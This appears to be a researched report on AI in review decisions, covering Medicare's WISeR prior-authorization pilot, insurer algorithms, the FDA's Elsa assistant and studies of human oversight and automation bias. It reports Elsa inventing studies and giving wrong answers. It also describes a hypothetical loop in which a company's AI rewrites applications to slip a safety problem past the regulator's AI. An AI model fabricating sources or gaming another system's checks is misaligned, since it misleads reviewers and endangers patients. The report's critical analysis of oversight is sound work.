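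Payment incentives do not readily explain the delays either, because an unanswered request earns a company nothing. They could explain refusals, but CMS cannot measure their effect in the pilot because all six companies work under the same 25% rate. The shared rate also can't fully explain why the companies differ. Virtix refused most of its requests in early 2026, while Innovaccer told Ohio doctors in August that it was approving about 80% of cases, presumably leaving out the 22% it had dismissed. The two companies may have received different kinds of requests, read the criteria differently or used software of different quality. By August, doctors had also had several more months to learn what paperwork to send.

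It is hard to isolate the software's effect in the Texas figures. PYMNTS reports that Cohere Health approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. If the first figure counts requests that software approved before a clinician looked at the rest, the clinician rule was working as CMS intended. But the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* says the review followed an initial refusal. In that case, the review overturned 22 of every 38 refusals, and either the first decision or the paperwork behind it was often faulty.

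Both Texas figures are below the 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare run by private insurers. The difference is weak evidence about accuracy. Medicare Advantage insurers require approval for many kinds of care, while CMS picked the WISeR services because they are prone to overuse, so a careful reviewer should refuse more of them.

There is almost no evidence about model error. EFF asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or invented information. According to EFF's page on the case, little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. The released records do include the companies' contracts and applications and a description of CMS's audit process. In its slides, Innovaccer says that it uses "multiple AI tools" and that people can misinterpret how it uses them, but it does not name the tools.

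The records can show how many requests a company refused, how long it took and what CMS knew about the problems, but not how many refusals were wrong, how many of those began with a mistaken recommendation from software, or how often a clinician overruled a mistaken recommendation. The clinician rule doesn't guarantee that refusals are sound, because clinicians may defer too readily to the software (automation bias). To measure these, CMS would have to record the software's recommendation and the clinician's decision for each request, then have independent doctors review a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing the recommendation or the decision.

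### Did patients lose care they needed?

Neprash and Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the results for the first six months. Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data covered all patients, not only those in Medicare, so use probably fell more among the patients the pilot affected.

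The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether the patients who went without these services needed them. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped offering a treatment because requesting authorization had become too much trouble. Counts of refusals would miss those patients, just as a funder's rejection rate misses researchers who never apply.

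CMS has reasons to expect much of the lost care was unnecessary. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more, and CMS cites an estimate that the programme spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unneeded surgery can also injure people. When Medicare introduced prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, evaluators found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. That is encouraging for WISeR, but an ambulance trip differs from a spinal injection, and people can be in severe pain for months without going to hospital or dying. CMS plans to track signs of untreated problems, such as new painkiller prescriptions, which would be a better test.

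### Where does the pilot stand?

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ruled that CMS had to submit its notice launching the WISeR pilot to Congress. GAO's reason, given in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), was that the notice was a rule that substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients. Hanson quotes GAO as finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO did not assess whether the companies' decisions were right.

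The ruling let opponents seek a quick vote on repeal, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. A House committee had approved a ban on funding for the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try again to stop it in the next spending bill.

If the program survives, it may expand. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delays like those of early 2026 would be far more dangerous for such urgent services.

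### What happened with earlier insurers' algorithms?

Two older disputes in the US concern software much simpler than an LLM. nH Predict, made by a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, compares a patient with records of past patients to predict how many days of care the patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. An average from past patients can be reasonable for planning, but many patients will need more days than the average, and the 1% target made the prediction a limit on their stay.

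Families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, claiming that it used the tool in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care and that the tool had a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. It cannot be the error rate for all patients, because people appeal only a small and unrepresentative fraction of denials. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue their breach-of-contract claims. The ruling did not decide whether any denial was wrong.

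Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was on a list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the system passed the bill to a company doctor to deny. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that it reviews bills after treatment, so it doesn't prevent care. Patients may still have to pay the bill themselves. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue, without deciding whether the denials were correct.

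In both disputes, outsiders knew roughly what the software did, because it followed one prediction or one list. The parties disagreed about how much independent judgment people added. With WISeR, outsiders don't know even roughly what the software does.

### How does one faulty rule affect a whole population?

When one program handles every case, a mistake in its rule affects everyone the rule applies to. Two government benefit scandals show how many people such a mistake can affect, although neither involved a language model.

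Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had earned too much to qualify for the welfare payments they had received. Eligibility depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals, so the system divided a person's annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 a fortnight while they were on benefits, when they actually had none, and could create a debt for every fortnight of an honest claim.

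Anyone with irregular work was exposed to the same error. The government expected people to disprove the debts with payslips that were sometimes years old. Between 2015 and 2019, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Robodebt's arithmetic was always correct, so testing whether the software followed its instructions would not have revealed the error.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks. Amnesty International found that the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. The model only chose whom to investigate, but officials then applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a wrong selection could ruin a family. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, and many had to repay tens of thousands of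 euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

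## How are safety and licensing regulators using AI in review?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices, and inspects the factories that make them. Its staff use AI to search, summarise and draft, and officials say that people make all the regulatory decisions. Officially, then, the FDA gives AI less authority than Medicare's contractors do. Thousands of people may take a wrongly approved drug before anyone connects it with their injuries, whereas a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a treatment usually learns of the refusal within days.

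### What does the FDA use AI for?

In May 2025 the FDA completed a pilot in which scientific reviewers tried a generative AI tool. In the FDA (2025) announcement, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said he was "blown away" by the pilot's success. He ordered every centre to adopt the technology by the end of June. The evidence in the announcement was a quotation from one official, who said the tool made it possible to do in minutes review tasks that had taken three days. The announcement did not include the number of reviewers or applications in the pilot, or how often the tool made mistakes.

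The FDA launched its assistant, Elsa, on 2 June. The agency listed uses such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, speeding up the review of clinical trial plans and identifying high-priority inspection targets. In December it added AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for work that included reviewing products before they go on sale. Staff could choose whether to use them. pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI* reports that the agency called the agents exploratory and said they would not make regulatory decisions.

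Most of these uses are at the first of the four degrees of automation, in which AI advises a reviewer. Inspections have reached the second, in which AI sorts the queue. A pilot that began in May 2026 uses AI to pick low-risk factories for a one-day inspection. If the AI wrongly classes a factory as low-risk, inspectors have less time to find the problem, so sorting can lead to a false acceptance even though people do the inspecting.

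FDA officials would not rule out letting AI make regulatory decisions in future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The agency had said that it did not use AI for enforcement, but Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) describes officials acknowledging that they use it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising.

### Reports of invented studies

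From the start, some FDA staff said Elsa was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025). Within a month of that report, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, told an industry meeting that Elsa "can't hallucinate", meaning that it can't invent facts or sources. When Regulatory Focus (2025) followed up, Walsh narrowed the claim, saying that Elsa could not hallucinate if staff used it on a library of documents that it had to cite, but that without one it could, "just like any other large language model".

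In July CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Some found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries. But Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* recounts that three said it made up studies, and that it gave wrong answers to basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children. Two employees told CNN that Elsa could not yet help with review itself because it had no access to companies' submissions.

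The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Walsh acknowledged the problem. An FDA spokesman told Gizmodo that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. CNN had described the three as current employees, and the spokesman did not answer when Gizmodo asked which facts were wrong. The agency did not say how often Elsa invented studies, and a few anonymous accounts cannot establish the rate.

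Requiring a model to cite its sources helps a reviewer check what a summary contains, but not what it leaves out. Suppose Elsa condenses a 20-page report into a paragraph and drops the one sentence about liver damage. Every remaining sentence may have a correct citation, and the reviewer would still have to read all 20 pages to discover the omission. At a drug regulator, this could be more dangerous than an invented study, because a reviewer can check whether a cited study exists.

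A summary can also give facts the wrong weight. Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, said in May 2026 that AI might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were better. Turow adds that AI's answers can vary from one query to the next.

### What changed in 2026?

Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude model. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the FDA moved Elsa to Google's Gemini. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, argue that the switch required rebuilding and revalidating the whole system, because its developers had tuned its document searches and prompts to Claude. They advise drug companies, which have an interest in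 finding grounds to challenge the agency's decisions, but their technical point is sound. Leading models differ widely in how many errors they find in scientific papers, even with the same prompt, so a test of Elsa on Claude would be weak evidence of how well it works on Gemini.

In May the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Reviewers no longer had to upload each document, which removed the main limitation staff had described to CNN. The connection also gave Elsa more influence over which documents a reviewer sees. By then the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools.

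The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. Checking every summary against the full documents would use up much of the time Elsa saves, and the agency is short of people to do it. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some of them. The agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

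Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, who introduced Elsa, had also left by July, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). One AI and regulatory specialist said it was unclear who now governed the agency's AI work. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

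### What has the FDA published about accuracy?

The FDA's announcements of the pilot, Elsa, the agents and Elsa 4.0 contain no accuracy figures. Officials cited an accuracy rate of 98% in May 2026, but it was for blacking out confidential information in records released to the public, not for judging whether a drug is safe. The agency also has an automated test, REN Bench, that compares the output of language models with FDA data. Its results would be more informative if they covered omissions from real applications as well as wrong answers.

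Under US government rules, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human. The label covers systems that serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, only two of the nearly 450 AI uses in the health department's latest inventory had that label, and neither was at the FDA, which is part of the department. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, 59% of AI uses had it.

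The low number may be correct if the department's AI only advises. But an AI system that selects which facts a reviewer sees can determine the outcome without recommending one. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's top court considered how much weight the bank gave the credit score, even though the score was labeled "advice". US agencies apply a similar test to themselves, and they have an incentive to conclude that their AI is not a principal basis for any decision. The same inventory lists a planned system that would "do the first cut at scoring" essays for health workers' scholarships, and the department did not class that as high-impact either.

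### Screening researchers for foreign ties

US agencies are also using AI to check whether researchers who receive public money have links to hostile governments. A watchdog found that the Pentagon's two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards, and the department said computers would do the screening. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) describes warnings from former intelligence officials and academics that people must still make the final decisions. Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the Transportation Department now also uses AI to screen applicants for research grants.

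The standard is hard to apply by searching for names alone, because publishing a paper with a scientist in China does not by itself disqualify an American researcher from Pentagon funding. The department has to consider the researcher's outside funding and affiliations, and software may misread when a partnership took place or what it involved. Such a mistake could let a spy go undetected or put an innocent person under suspicion. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges.

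Even an accurate tool would leave people with a lot to check. Suppose, hypothetically, that 27 of the 27,000 awards involve a serious hidden tie, and that the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 24 awards correctly and about 1,350 wrongly. Two overseers would each have nearly 700 flags to investigate, almost all of them false, and the software would miss about three real cases. When real cases are this rare, most flags will be false unless the false-alarm rate is very low.

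### Why can't a short pilot measure dangerous approvals?

Rarity causes a different problem when an agency wants to know whether AI makes it approve dangerous products. Suppose one approval in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agency tries out an AI reviewer on 200 applications that it goes on to approve. The chance that none of them is dangerous is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

If one in 1,000 approvals is dangerous, there is an 82% chance that the pilot contains none. If AI doubled that rate to two in 1,000, the chance would still be 67%.

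| Approvals in the pilot | Chance of no dangerous approvals if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if the rate is 2 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.2% |

Even if none of 200 approved drugs proves dangerous, the true rate of dangerous approvals could statistically be as high as 1.5%, or 15 times the rate in the example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from one to two per 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need about 23,500 approvals made with AI and as many made without it, which is more new drugs than any regulator approves.

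The arithmetic also holds only if the agency can recognise a dangerous approval when the pilot ends. Some harms appear only after years of use, or once many more people have taken the drug than took part in its trials. Because a pilot can measure time savings from the first day but not the most serious harms, it will tend to make AI look good. AI companies have the same difficulty when they decide whether a new model is safe to release.

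An agency could learn more by testing reviewers on cases with known answers. It could mix old applications for drugs that it later withdrew for safety reasons with applications for drugs that proved safe, and have some reviewers assess them with AI and others without. A hundred withdrawn drugs would provide more information about false acceptances than thousands of ordinary approvals. The model might have learned about the withdrawals in training, so the test would have to account for that. Planting new faults in old applications would avoid this problem, though AI reviewers of scientific papers seem to find planted errors more easily than real ones.

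### What if both sides use AI?

Drug companies have begun to use language models too. Drug Discovery News' *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA's new AI tool* mentions Weave Bio, a company whose software uses them to prepare applications to start human trials. With Elsa at the other end, an application could pass through a closed circle:

1. The company's model drafts a summary of the trial data and plays down an ambiguous safety problem.
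2. The company runs the draft through another AI tool to find what the agency's software might flag, then revises it.
3. The agency's model summarises the application and does not mention the problem.
4. A human reviewer reads the agency's summary and sees no reason to look further.

The circle is most dangerous if the models share weaknesses, because even a moderate correlation between their errors can make it several times more likely that both will fail on the same warning.

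Law firms already advise companies to prepare for AI readers. In *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, Wagner recommends consistent terms, clear cross-references and conclusions that readers can trace to the data. These changes would also help human reviewers, and a company's own AI might find mistakes before the agency does. Wagner also warns that AI-written public comments can create an illusion of consensus, which the agency's AI may then pass on. Musser's example suggests that a large number of comments could easily mislead a tool that counts conclusions without weighing them.

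Wagner, Turow and Hogan Lovells do not measure how using AI on both sides of a review affects approvals. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on correlated errors, which used exam questions, CVs and pairs of sentences. Those experiments make the danger plausible but do not show how large it is for drug applications.

Monoculture could also develop between countries. The European Medicines Agency has its own AI project, called Regulus. If regulators in different countries came to rely on similar models in similar ways, a second country's review would be less likely to catch the first country's mistakes.

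### The case for AI in safety review

Human reviewers miss things too, partly because finding the relevant documents takes so long. FDA officials say that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information. In Athni's example, a reviewer assessing a new implant may need earlier submissions, approvals of related devices, trial results and injury reports, all from separate systems. A tool that searches these systems together could find a warning the reviewer would have missed, and so prevent a false acceptance.

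Wagner argues that AI could also apply the same standard to thousands of applications, whereas human reviewers differ in how they judge. This requires the model to give the same answer each time, and FDA officials say it does not always do so.

The argument for speed is stronger, especially for deadly diseases such as pancreatic cancer. But the time savings reported so far are for individual tasks, not the review of whole submissions. The "six minutes" in Wagner's title refers to tasks that used to take two or three days. Whether drugs reach patients sooner depends on how much of the total review time those tasks take up and how long staff spend checking the results.

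An agency most concerned with avoiding wrongful approvals could let AI raise concerns but never settle them. A reviewer would read the application first, and the AI would then look for contradictions, missing data and old warnings that the reviewer had overlooked. False alarms would take some of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer would be no worse informed if the AI missed something. Medicare's pilot does the opposite, letting software approve a request alone but not refuse one. For a drug regulator, using AI only to raise concerns would be safer than having it summarise the application first, but it would do little to shorten reviews, which was the FDA's purpose in adopting Elsa.

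## Do human sign-off and audits catch the machine's mistakes?

The FDA and the "la Caixa" Foundation rely on human sign-off, meaning that a person must approve the machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Medicare's WISeR pilot does the same for refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, including the EU's data protection law and AI Act. Research funders also favour it. In *Funding by Algorithm* (2025), a handbook based on work with 13 funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues stress that they do not advocate automated funding decisions.

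An institution can require human sign-off without first finding out how often its AI is wrong. But the person signing can catch a mistake only if they have the time and skill to judge the case, information that did not come from the AI, and the freedom to disagree. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too little time to judge a case. An FDA reviewer who sees only Elsa's summary lacks independent information. Small obstacles can also discourage disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labelling work and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An insurer creates the same obstacle if it lets clinicians confirm a refusal with one click but makes them write a justification for overruling it.

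### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem it did not flag. Recent experiments have mostly tested how people respond to wrong advice, so they provide less evidence about problems the machine did not flag.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, recruited in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning,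 compared with 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case.

No group in the trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice that the second group did not get, rather than from the bad advice.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

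| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong so often. But staff might trust a more accurate tool even more, which could make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

Other experiments report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. That rate isn't comparable with the mammogram results, because it also counts assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure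 did not make the introduced mistakes more frequent, but it appeared to make them more severe.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Because of this tendency, called algorithm aversion, a human check can add errors as well as remove them.

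An experiment for the European Commission shows that scepticism about the machine doesn't make someone a good overseer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

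Participants often overruled the AI, but no more often when it was discriminatory. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The biased AI still changed the outcome, because people working alone had favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment with a worse result, in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

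How often people overrule a machine is weak evidence of whether their sign-off works. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be deferring too much, but a prisoner can have an unusually high risk and still not reoffend, so these two figures alone can't show whether they are.

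### Do training, liability or warnings help?

Training did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice, and making the signer personally responsible may not help either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 doctors in China diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and decided whether to change their own. Doctors told they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Doctors told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6%, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the doctors who were reminded of their responsibility at the moment they disagreed with the AI did clearly better, scoring 71.7%. Each group had just 24 doctors, and such reminders might lose their effect once people have seen hundreds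 of them.

Warnings about particular cases also look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on how three models from different families rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the traffic light can help only when the other models recognise the mistake, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

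Working with a faulty AI may also affect a person's later judgment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people sorted images by whether they had more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People with the AI misclassified that type 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people without it. In a second phase, the rates were 24% and 6%. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes only reduced their error rate to 32% in the first phase, but reduced it to 15% in the second. An institution that wants an independent check on its AI should therefore assign that check to people who don't work with the AI every day.

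### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that sign-off can do harm even when nobody expects it to be perfect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the overseeing expected of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who signs, and can blame that person when a decision goes wrong. Asking for "meaningful" oversight does not solve the problem, because it still assumes that people are capable of it.

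One public register of government algorithms tells citizens that Avola, a decision-support tool, makes no decisions automatically because a caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may defer to the tool because it appears simply to apply the law.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human check works, before adopting it. The public would then review the case. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a study of 1,411 professionals by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, similarly calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases.

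The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm helped workers decide which cases to investigate. Admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers directed more investigations towards higher-risk children but did not follow the algorithm mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

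AI assistance has also helped in tests of court work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined the review of debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. People with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents worked faster, and made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance owed and about 50% fewer in checking the debtor's address.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the experiments showing it used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. The radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan are exceptions, because they were experts who showed the bias while doing something close to their jobs.

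These results show that people can make good use of an AI's help, but not that they can make up for a bad system's mistakes, because neither the child protection workers nor the court reviewers had a tool that researchers had deliberately made faulty. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, cited in *Humanwashing* (2026), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped where the AI did not outperform people. Human sign-off may therefore add less accuracy as AI reviewers improve, though it could still matter for the cases that even an excellent AI gets wrong.

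Green's conclusion that sign-off by itself proves nothing is better supported than the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Whether a human check works depends on the task, the tool and the design of the process, so each institution has to test its own checks.

### Who should judge first?

Most systems show the AI's verdict first and ask a person to confirm or change it. Another option is for the person to judge the case before seeing the AI's verdict, then compare the two. Agudo and colleagues tested both orders with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged whether each of three defendants was probably guilty. A fictitious AI gave the right answer for the first two defendants and the wrong answer for the third.

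| | AI's verdict first | Person judges first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person's own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| AI wrong: response to the AI's verdict correct | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| AI right: own judgment correct for both defendants | 63.2% | 35.1% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were much more often right about the third defendant. But most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the verdict and could revise their answer, and the remaining 9-point difference could be chance. When the AI was right, people who saw its verdict first did far better. An institution whose AI is usually right might therefore make more correct decisions overall by showing the verdict first, while weakening the check that sign-off is supposed to provide.

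*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, also found benefits from showing the AI's answer first. The 70 American doctors in the trial scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% without AI. The trial was too small to detect a 3-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

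Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' answers influenced the AI. When doctors entered their answers first, all three of their initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A blind first reading gives two independent opinions only if the AI can't see the person's answer either.

Blind judging requires a person to read every case in full, and comparing the person's verdict with the AI's can't reveal mistakes that both make. The method is most useful if the institution keeps the person's first answer rather than letting them overwrite it. When the two verdicts differ, a third reviewer could decide between them without knowing which came from the AI.

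Checking only the cases the AI marks for rejection, as WISeR does, takes less reviewer time. The 46 applications that "la Caixa" reviewers reinstated show that people checking an AI's rejections do not always defer to it. But nobody examines false acceptances unless the other cases get a full review later. Reviewers also know that the AI marked every case they see for rejection. Mixing in some cases the AI accepted would hide its verdicts and provide a check on its acceptances.

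*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect of adding human review of cases that an AI had not flagged in SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, checking only the flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions within the programme's target for payment errors. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases would raise the number to 27. With a less sensitive AI, the numbers would be 17 and 25. The extra review helps because the AI cannot detect some types of error.

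### Does adding a person improve an AI's review?

In peer review, people may also work with an AI as they write, instead of approving its verdict afterwards. Ashia Livaudais and Dmitri Iourovitski tested this in 2024 and presented the results at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into scientific publishing. Their study, *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, randomly divided 133 participants into 60 reviewers and 73 meta-reviewers, who rated reviews of 100 manuscripts from 0 to 5. Human reviews scored 3.3 on average.

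| AI tool | AI alone | AI with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Each combination scored higher than the AI or the human alone. But meta-reviewers who knew that AI might be involved gave lower scores (3.0, versus 3.7 from the others), a larger gap than most in the table. They were also right only 39% of the time when they tried to identify AI-generated reviews, so a journal cannot count on its editors to notice them.

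The researchers work for Symby Labs, which makes the tool with the highest scores, and they used a convenience sample. More important for sign-off, the ratings measured how good a review seemed, not whether the reviewer had removed the AI's mistakes. A person could make an AI's review clearer and more persuasive while leaving in a false criticism.

### What can a random audit show?

Institutions learn about some false acceptances because accepted papers get readers and approved drugs get users. Rejected cases usually disappear. To measure accuracy on them, an institution has to review some at random, including ones that nobody has complained about:

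1. Draw a random sample from all the rejected cases.
2. Mix them with accepted cases and give them to independent reviewers, without any verdicts.
3. Count how many of the rejected cases should have passed.

If the reviewers find no mistakes, the rate of wrong rejections is not necessarily zero. Suppose a share *p* of all rejections is wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong ones is

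(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, the audit rules out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit of 300 random rejections finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%, with about 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

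| Random rejections audited, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

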